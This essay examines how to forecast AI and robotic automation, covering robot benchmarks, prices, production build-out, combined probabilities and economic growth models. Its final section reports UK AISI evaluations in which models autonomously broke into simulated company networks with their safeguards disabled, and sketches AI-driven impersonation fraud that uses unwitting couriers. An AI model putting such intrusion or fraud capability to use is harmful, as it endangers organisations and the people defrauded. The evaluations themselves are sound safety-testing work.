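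Roboticists have therefore turned to tournaments. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of control programs, and the results give each program an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes this as a good fit for a field in which every trial is expensive. But Elo ratings are relative, so they would not change if every program improved by the same amount, and they can't show when robots will be good enough to assemble a cupboard. Some teams have also exploited the system by volunteering to judge and then leaving many of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

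Humanoid robots' sprint times have improved quickly, but they are a poor measure of progress on tasks that involve handling objects. At Beijing's humanoid robot games in 2025, the winner ran 100 metres in 21.5 seconds. A year later the best time was 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, though the robot couldn't stop and crashed into the barrier. Running and dancing are comparatively easy to practise in simulation because, as one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Picking up a pillow or a bag of crisps is harder to simulate because the object changes shape when the robot grips it.

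Comparing robots with software on METR's scale overstates the robots' ability. Their tasks of a few minutes would put them where software was in 2023, but GPT-4 did its four-minute tasks without special training for each one, while the robots usually had hours of practice at theirs. A forecast also needs a rate of improvement, which this comparison doesn't provide.

A forecaster can estimate the rate of progress roughly from fixed lists of tasks. In September 2025 Holson published 15 challenges that he expected to require real advances, such as peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its robot succeeded 52% of the time on average and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Holson published a harder list in January 2026, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than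 seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. Rating Rivière and Denain's 14 tasks again each year would be slower but more informative, because the criteria for those tasks include transfer and actual use.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives a short series of scores for general-purpose chatbots from several companies, which controlled a range of robots, mostly in simulation. On its combined scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview, less than a year newer, scored 0.389. The scale mixes kitchen tasks with much simpler problems such as balancing a pendulum. When the models had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, for example to put a plate on a stove, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time.

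Small changes to the setup greatly affected the results. Adding a cursor that identified the object it pointed at and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. All the models also did better when they supervised a *policy*, a network already trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. On familiar tasks, however, the policy did better unsupervised. On three new tasks that the policy never completed alone, only Mythos Preview succeeded more than occasionally. The series is therefore better evidence of whether general models can help a robot in unfamiliar situations than of when robot hands will be good enough.

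### Robot founders and sceptics

The most confident forecasts come from people who build robots. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian company Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. He reasons that AI can already plan long tasks, so once a robot can reliably perform the individual movements, it could do the whole job almost immediately. According to the same article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model that was not designed for robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm. *The One Nine Thesis* made an even bolder forecast, suggesting that robots could handle objects in general at human speed, with 90% reliability, by the end of 2026.

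In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, the investors François Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo helps to sell robots in Europe, including AgiBot's, so he stands to gain from early dates.

Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. He too has an interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors keep asking why it doesn't build humanoids. His main argument is that machine learning worked in other fields because engineers first prepared the data. In speech recognition, they usually cut the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate its frequencies before the system learns from it, using methods that come partly from telephone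 companies' research into what a listener needs to hear. Brooks sees similar preparation behind image recognition and language models. By contrast, Figure and Tesla plan to teach their robots dexterity from videos of people's hands, which contain no information about touch or force.

Holson's first list was a good test of this argument, and Brooks had recommended it to show how far robots had to go. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. He had assumed turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by recording more demonstrations.

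That result is evidence against Brooks's view on touch, at least for these tasks. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that skills don't generalise, because the company trained its robot on each task separately and the robot still failed about half the time. Understanding AI, after interviews with many roboticists, expects solving the remaining problems to take "many years — maybe even decades".

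| Forecaster | What robots could do | When |
|---|---|---|
| *The One Nine Thesis* | Handle objects in general at human speed, 90% reliably | End of 2026 |
| Gajewski | Assemble copies of themselves | By 2028 |
| Candelon and Asséo | Handle parts on assembly lines | By 2029 |
| Candelon and Asséo | Restock shelves and serve customers | By 2031 |
| Candelon and Asséo | Provide general help at home | 2036 to 2041 |
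| Understanding AI | Overcome all the main obstacles to replacing workers | Many years, perhaps decades |
| Brooks | Do any manual job a person can do | Not within decades |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of task. The 2029 date for assembly lines is compatible with Brooks's view of all manual work. Candelon and Asséo's order, from orderly settings to homes, fits Rivière and Denain's ratings well, although the number of years is a guess. A forecaster should therefore give each physical task on the list its own date, based on how far people can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. Chip factories are unusually orderly, but repairs are harder to arrange for a robot because they happen when something has gone wrong.

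Brooks also offers a base rate for new research ideas, which he says take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration. If the relevant idea is building robot control on large pretrained models, which took off around 2022, that demonstration would come between 2032 and 2042. This range looks too late for simple tasks, since Rivière and Denain already consider laundry folding and bedroom tidying validated in the lab, but it looks reasonable for furniture assembly. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks adds that one of his own ideas from 40 years ago took 30 years to start becoming practical, although a single example chosen by its inventor is weak evidence.

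### Falling prices

Righetti's lab has a humanoid from the mid-2000s that cost about $1 million new. A comparable Chinese machine now costs around $50,000. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to roughly $23,000.

Brooks doubts that prices can keep falling this way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines moving real loads can't follow the path of computer chips. He thinks today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so prices might eventually fall fourfold. Unitree's average price fell 3.6-fold in two years, which seems to be nearly all of the fourfold drop he suggests. But an average can also fall because customers buy smaller robots, and Unitree's G1 is only about four feet tall. A robot that size may not be able to lift what a warehouse worker lifts.

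The robot itself also accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots, according to a McKinsey partner's estimate cited by Jacobs in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. Most of the rest goes to systems that protect people from heavy, fast equipment. At that ratio, a 72% cut in the robot's price lowers the total by only about 14%. Lighter humanoids might need fewer of these systems, which would lower the total more than another price cut.

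### How fast factories could make them

Epoch AI's April 2026 report on robot production starts from the moment when robots become useful enough for nearly unlimited demand. It assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly leaves out robots that help to build other robots. These are its estimates of current output and of what the world could be making, per year, by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027:

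| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible yearly output, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable; 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable; 8–15 million most likely |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No separate estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable; 300–500 million ambitious |
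| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from past surges alone |

The figure for robot arms agrees with industry data that Candelon and Asséo cite. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, which implies about 600,000 worldwide. The humanoid trend is much less reliable because it starts from a few hundred machines, and Epoch AI says few buyers need humanoids for productive work. Over 60% of the humanoids shipped between January and June 2026 were for entertainment, research and data collection, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by the Hindustan Times.

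To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up robot production, Epoch AI looked at past emergencies. US fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War reached its height and 2.8-fold a year under wartime demand, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier rose from 1.32 to 1.91, a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI applies this range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to seven months.

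The range leaves out some of Epoch AI's own cases. For the small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine, the multiplier rose by a factor of only 1.2. US synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year. It is also unclear which way the comparison errs. A robot that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than any of these products did, but a wartime government can order a car company to make tanks.

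The first delay is the time it takes to build robot factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and Epoch AI considers six to nine months realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

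Epoch AI estimates from battery and car factories that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run those plants. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. At that ratio, those plants' floor space would need almost 800,000 workers. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, but the estimate holds only if that improvement is more than sixfold.

Most humanoid robot components are plentiful. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision *reducers*, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one kind of precision reducer. Suppliers make about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other uses. Epoch AI expects supply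 to grow about fourfold by 2030 on existing plans, or 10 to 30 times if demand surges, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

These figures assume fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI says that such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. The ceiling would then fall from 5–15 million to about 2–5 million. So if Brooks is right that useful robots need much better hands, capable robots will arrive later and the build-out will be slower.

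### A worked build-out

Suppose the milestone requires 10 million humanoids at work. Production starts at 16,000 in 2025, and assume that it doubles every nine months, the pace to which Epoch AI expects growth to slow by the end of 2027. Yearly output then multiplies by *g* = 2^(12/9), or 2.52. The number built from 2025 to the end of year *N* is

16,000 × (*g*^(*N* − 2024) − 1) / (*g* − 1)

| Year | Built that year | Total built |
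|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2027 | 102,000 | 158,000 |
| 2029 | 645,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2030 | 1.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 2031 | 4.1 million | 6.8 million |
| 2032 | 10.3 million | 17 million |

The fleet passes 10 million during 2032. Output in 2030 is at the low end of what Epoch AI considers clearly achievable after a surge in demand. Output in 2032 would need about 20 plants of the size described above and 20 times the present supply of reducers. That increase in reducer supply would be demanding, but it is within the range Epoch AI considers plausible by 2030.

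The growth rate matters much more than the size of the fleet:

| Output doubles every | 10 million built by | 100 million built by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2030 | 2032 |
| 9 months | 2032 | 2034 |
| 12 months | 2034 | 2037 |
| 24 months | 2041 | 2047 |

Slow robots would cause only a short delay. If each one takes ten times as long as a person, replacing 10 million full-time workers takes about 29 million robots. If output doubles every nine months, building the extra robots adds little more than a year. Forecasters disagree much more about how fast output will grow. Elon Musk has said that Tesla alone could be making a million humanoid robots a year by 2030. FEV Consulting, which advises robot manufacturers, expects about a million to be working worldwide by 2035, which implies that output doubles only every two and a half years.

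The calculation's central weakness is that nobody will buy 10 million robots that can't do useful work. Suppose instead that output levels off at 200,000 a year, and robots become capable only at the start of 2035. If output then doubles every nine months, the world has 10 million capable robots in less than four years and 100 million in just over six. Lee allows ten to twenty years to reach 100 million, which from the same start would mean that output doubles every 16 to 36 months.

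Robots also need replacing. If each lasts three years, maintaining a fleet of 10 million takes about 3.3 million new machines a year. That is slightly more than the 3 million a year at the top of Epoch AI's clearly achievable range for 2030, so production held at that rate could not sustain 10 million humanoids.

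## Combining the separate forecasts

A milestone that needs both kinds of task can't arrive before the slower kind is ready, and then it has to wait for enough robots. Let *I* be the date when AI can do the information-intensive tasks, *R* the date when robots can do the physical ones, and *B* the length of the build-out in years. The date of the milestone is

*T* = max(*I*, *R*) + *B*

In the invented chip factory, AI could diagnose every fault by 2029 and robots could carry out the repairs by 2040. If it takes three years to build and install the robots, the factory can run without people from 2043. Changing the diagnosis date to 2027 or 2038 would not affect that result.

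Adding the build-out to the later date assumes that nobody installs robots before the software is finished. If capable robots come first, a company could install them and have people direct them from a control room. The date is then max(*I*, *R* + *B*). Both formulas give the same answer when the robots come last, as most forecasters expect.

The rule doesn't apply to a milestone such as half of all working hours, where more progress on one kind of task can make up for less on the other.

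### Why dependence matters

Since the dates are uncertain, the forecaster has to combine probabilities. Suppose the information part has an 80% chance of being ready by 2035 and the physical part has a 50% chance. The chance of both is

*P*(both) = *P*(information) × *P*(physical, given information)

If the two are independent, the software being ready doesn't change the chance that the robots are ready, and the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If they are fully dependent, the robots are ready only in futures where the software is ready too, so the chance of both is 50% and the chance of robots given the software is 62.5%. The chance of both could also fall below 40%, to as little as 30%, if progress on one part slowed progress on the other, for instance because both needed the same scarce engineers.

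The table extends the example to other years, again with invented figures.

| By the start of | Information part | Physical part | Both, if independent | Both, if fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2035 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2040 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| 2045 | 95% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

The median date for both parts is 2035 with full dependence and about 2037 with independence. This two-year gap grows with the number of parts. If a repair robot needs ten skills and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance of having all ten by then is 90% with full dependence and 35% with independence.

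Taking the later of two medians as the median date for both parts arriving is also a mistake. If each part has an even chance of arriving by 2035 and the two are independent, the chance that both arrive by then is 25%.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots mainly lack better "brains", and the answer determines how closely to link the software and robot forecasts. If Cotra is right that they do, early software would also mean early robots. Even if Lee is right, the two forecasts aren't fully independent, because a war over Taiwan or a collapse in AI investment would delay both software and robots.

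### When AI speeds up robotics

Much of the research needed to build better robots is information work, so automating information work early can bring forward the date for physical work. Suppose that in 2026 robotics has 12 years of research left at the pace of human researchers, so that robots would be capable of physical work in 2038. From 2029, AI systems take over enough of the research to triple the pace. Nine years of work remain at that point, and they take three years to complete, so the robots are ready in 2032.

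If the build-out then takes five years and research does not shorten it, the milestone arrives in 2037 instead of 2043. In this case, AI halves the time to capable robots, from 12 years to six, but cuts the time to the milestone by only about a third, from 17 years to 11.

| Effect on the pace of research from 2029 | Robots capable | Build-out complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 2043 |
| Twice as fast | mid-2033 | mid-2038 |
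| Three times as fast | 2032 | 2037 |
| Ten times as fast | late 2029 | late 2034 |
| Infinitely fast | 2029 | 2034 |

Tripling the pace saves six years, and any further increase can save at most three more. The date when AI starts to help also matters, because each year's delay in that date delays the robots by eight months.

The example also assumes that AI can speed up every part of the research. If three of the nine remaining years are spent waiting for hardware tests, such as bending a wire 20 million times to see whether it breaks, AI shortens only the other six. The robots then arrive in 2034, and even infinitely fast researchers couldn't deliver them before 2032.

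On Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, Cotra asks how large the speed-up would be if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028. She measures it as the years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within months and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, progress speeds up only as AI automates the physical supply chain it depends on, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect somewhat faster research at most, or just enough help to stop progress from stagnating. In the worked example, the date for capable robots would stay close to 2038 on the sceptics' view and move to almost immediately after 2029 on the fastest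 view.

Existing estimates of the speed-up mostly concern AI research, not robotics. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Using a multiplier of 300 in the robotics example would be wrong, because robotics trials often need a real robot, while AI researchers can run their experiments inside a data centre.

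Experts also disagree about how strong the feedback will be within AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding and then gradually becomes able to do AI research. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The disagreement is still a good reason to try several multipliers.

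### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra's forecast relies heavily on this feedback. She treats the automation of AI research as the stage that makes the later ones possible, rather than dating software and robots independently. Her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defines each stage by what would happen to a sector if everyone in it stopped working.

If all the people were removed from farming, the tractors and harvesters would stand still and output would fall by 100%. The same has always been true of every major sector. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the machines could first produce something on their own, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can now only make the computer play worse.

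Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to *AI production*, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. The parity dates below are her medians, as reported in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research ("SWE" means software engineering). The other dates are rough estimates based on the intervals and order she describes.

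| Threshold | If all the people stopped working | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Some output would continue | By about 2028 | Between 2031 and mid-2032 |
| Parity | Output would fall less than if the AI stopped | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise | By about early 2031 | After mid-2032 |

Cotra thinks AI research may already be very close to adequacy, although her best guess is that AI agents working without people would get stuck within weeks. It would be hard to tell when AI had reached adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to agents that could barely keep it going. She expects the equivalent of millions of researchers to be working on AI at parity, compared with thousands today, so she allows only about a year from parity to supremacy.

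She expects the resulting AI systems would learn new skills, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips, from orders of magnitude less data. After that, AI production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. If scarce training data is the main obstacle for robots, learning from less data would remove it, but would help less with robot fingers that wear out or a shortage of precision gears.

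Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, gives somewhat later medians of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in AI production. He also requires AI to reach parity at everything needed to win wars, which may account for part of the difference. He made most of his revisions in February and March 2026.

Cotra's parity medians are two and a half years apart, and Greenblatt's are nearly four years apart. But the gap between two medians can differ from the median time between the events. Suppose each of two consecutive stages independently has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each stage has a median of two years, but the chance that both take two years is 36%, so the median for the two together is 12 years. The medians for finishing the first and second stages are therefore ten years apart, although the second stage will probably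 take two years.

For example, in a Redwood Research forecast, Greenblatt's median dates for AI research parity and for AI that outperforms the best human experts at remote work are about three and a half years apart, but his median estimate of the time between the two stages is about 1.75 years. He says the stages are correlated, so if the first came in mid-2028, he would expect the second to follow even sooner.

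Cotra's typical wait between parity in research and parity in production is therefore probably less than two and a half years, which leaves little time for a build-out. If robot output started at 200,000 a year and doubled every nine months, factories would make only two or three million robots in that time. That could be enough, because parity doesn't require machines to do everything, and companies might adapt existing robots or start building earlier. But besides capable software, Cotra's dates still require either that factories expand quickly or that the AI supply chain need fewer robots than it seems to.

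Her short-term odds also show how strongly she links the stages. According to a forum summary of her Planned Obsolescence post, in January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year and a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI. Assuming self-sufficient AI requires automated research, these odds imply that if research is automated in 2026, there is a 25% chance of self-sufficient AI the same year. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their odds would give a 0.25% chance of both, which is ten times too low.

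### Which tasks can hold back growth

Taking the later date treats every task on the list as essential. Economists usually ask how much output the economy loses when some tasks are left undone or are still done by people. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) models economic growth when AGI makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He divides that work into *bottleneck* work, without which growth would eventually reach a limit, and *supplementary* work, which isn't needed for growth to continue.

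In the model, the amount of each task done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

Here *L* is the human labour spent on the task, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

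Fortune (2026) summarises the second result as most jobs not being important enough to replace. It quotes Restrepo's suggestion that computing power might go instead to critical problems, such as reducing existential risks. The choice of milestone therefore matters, because "AI no longer needs people in order for the economy to grow" depends only on the bottleneck tasks, while "No human has a job" might never happen in the model, even though AI could do every job.

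Wages in the model settle at the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. Labour's share of income still falls to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the supply of labour doesn't. If the economy has 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace every worker, labour earns 1% of income. Workers can still earn the same amount as before, because the economy is much larger. *Discussion*, a published response by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), praises Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms that allow a rigorous debate.

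In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) separates cognitive tasks from physical ones and assumes that the physical ones need far more computing power to automate. For some essential physical tasks, he sets the computing power required, α, to infinity, so that no amount can replace people. The model treats computing power as the only requirement for automating a task, and it gives no dates.

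In his main example, output *Y* depends on cognitive work *X*c and physical work *X*p:

*Y* = *A* × *X*c^(1−β) × *X*p^β

*A* stands for general productivity, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much physical work matters. With infinite α, people keep doing the physical work, and in a competitive economy their share of income settles at β. If β is 0.5, workers receive half of all income, however much computing power there is. Their wages rise along with output, so the people who replace pumps would become very rich. Growth slows but doesn't stop. With β at 0.5, a fixed workforce and no other gains in productivity, computing power that grows by 20% a year raises output by about 10% a year.

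Labour keeps a lasting share of income under the assumption that machines can never do some essential physical tasks. If α is enormous but finite and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take over those tasks and labour's share falls to zero, as Restrepo predicts. Bara also shows that people could keep the tasks even with a finite α if computing power stopped growing before machines had enough to do them. Moravec's paradox makes a high α plausible, but it isn't evidence that α is infinite, because human bodies already do the work with a finite amount of energy and matter.

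Bara's numerical example should not be read as a forecast. In it, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But Bara puts the world's AI computing power at 10²² operations per second and then uses that number as the total for a whole year, which is about 30 million times too small. Correcting only this error cuts the wait for physical work from 92 years to about six. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers. With the error corrected and a billion workers, the wait is about 44 years, or 13 if computing power doubles every year instead of growing by 22%. None of these figures includes the time needed to collect training data or manufacture robots.

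Under the formula, more cognitive work can also make up for scarce physical work. This may be reasonable for a whole economy, where better planning can reduce the number of repairs. It describes a single factory poorly, because once a pump has seized, planning can't replace the physical work of repairing it. The rule of the later date therefore suits forecasts of a factory without people, while someone forecasting economic growth should expect large effects before robots can do everything.

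### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, take the task-by-task method much further. They entered the essay in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They take this to mean systems already at work on a large scale. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

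| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
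| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the separate forecasts gives 0.4%. Doubts about robots lower this total surprisingly little, since it would rise only to 0.7% if good robots were certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe robots as much worse than human bodies but expect AGI to speed up their development.

The lowest probability is the 16% for cost. Sanders, who co-wrote the essay while working at OpenAI, has a doctorate in semiconductor physics. He and Allyn-Feuer estimate that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a human brain, and they expect chips to improve by a factor of 10 to 100 in the time available. AGI would therefore have to use at least 1,000 times less computation than a brain, and they are very unsure whether it will.

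The essay concedes that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Its ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, but even ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. If the essay's first five steps were certain, the combined probability would be 38%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2%. Six stages at even odds each would give 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, although a single surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong.

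Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of what goes wrong, starting with the failure to condition properly. If Trump had already won most of the primaries, he would be a much stronger candidate than he was when Silver assessed him in August, so Silver should have given the later stages much higher odds. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability of 95% or 99%, and they tend to list steps as necessary when they can be bypassed. If the right figure for each of ten steps is 80% and a cautious forecaster writes 70%, the combined probability falls from 11% to 3%.

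Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to AGI, apart from one firm assumption that it will run on semiconductor chips. They also say they did condition on earlier success. In a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than now, which raises the odds. But they also think such a world faces more risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics, which lowers them.

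This is a good answer to the charge that they forgot to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. It is less convincing about timing, because the calculation records only whether each step is done by 2043, not how early. They assume a 10% chance of a depression within 20 years and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI beyond 2043. A short delay would be enough if AGI were otherwise on course for 2042, but the delay would have to last eight years if AGI were on course for 2035. A forecaster who expects the technical steps to finish early should therefore give the later steps better odds, even with the same view of wars and depressions.

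The feedback from AI to research could matter even more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will rapidly improve hardware, because chips are running into physical limits on energy use. Cotra expects each stage to make the next much faster. Her median for parity in AI production is mid-2032, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a broader milestone less than a 1% chance by 2043. The number of steps alone can't explain this difference, because her forecast also requires several things to happen in order.

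### Using whole scenarios

A forecaster can avoid these problems by using a few complete scenarios instead of a long chain of steps. In each, the forecaster sets a date for the software, decides what that date implies for the robots, and then adds the build-out. The table shows this for the robotics example, with invented weights and a five-year build-out in every scenario.

| Scenario | Weight | Robots capable | Build-out complete |
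|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the pace of robotics research from 2029 | 40% | 2032 | 2037 |
| AI doesn't speed up robotics | 35% | 2038 | 2043 |
| Robots need a new learning method that takes another 20 years | 25% | 2058 | 2063 |

The milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2037 and a 75% chance of arriving by 2043, so the median is 2043. Raising the weight on the fast scenario from 40% to 55% moves the median to 2037. Two people who disagree slightly about feedback can therefore report medians six years apart.

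Scenarios also handle disruptions better than a single yes-or-no factor. A war that delayed everything by three years would move the fast scenario to 2040, still in time for a 2043 deadline, but would move the scenario without a speed-up to 2046.

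## Risks that do not wait for robots

Slow progress in robotics would delay factories that run without people, but someone who wants to cause harm with AI can still rely on people for the physical work. To estimate when a particular risk will arise, a forecaster can list the steps that lead to the harm and mark each one as information-intensive or physical. The forecaster can then ask whether people with the necessary skill would do the physical steps willingly, for pay or because someone has deceived them.

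In one kind of fraud, callers pretend to be from a bank and persuade people to hand over cash. Choosing victims and making the calls is information work. Collecting the cash is physical work, but a fraudster can pay a courier who doesn't know what is in the envelope. AI that made convincing calls would therefore let one person run this fraud on a large scale, limited mainly by the supply of couriers, long before robots could collect the cash.

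When people can do every physical step, the robotics date *R* and the build-out *B* drop out of the formula *T* = max(*I*, *R*) + *B*. The date of the risk is then the information-work date *I*, plus however long it takes someone to start using the software for that purpose.

A forecaster can check how much a risk depends on robots by estimating how far its date would move if robots came ten years later than expected. The estimate must assume that software stays on schedule, because a general slowdown in AI progress would delay all these risks as well as the robots.

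### Cyberattacks

Finding a weakness in a network, writing tools to exploit it and copying the data are all information-intensive tasks. A cyberattack can cause physical damage, as when a hospital has to cancel operations, but attackers do this through equipment that is already connected. A few targets may require entering a building, which a person could do without a robot.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures 80% time horizons on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the slower pace and almost sixfold at the faster one.

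Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can no longer measure the strongest models well.

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes the newest range, which, unlike an earlier one, has strong security controls and no planted route for the model to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

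| Range | Network | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Small, hardened | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

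The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and automated protection was running but no security team was watching. Some standard Windows defences were off, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or evade a capable security team. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

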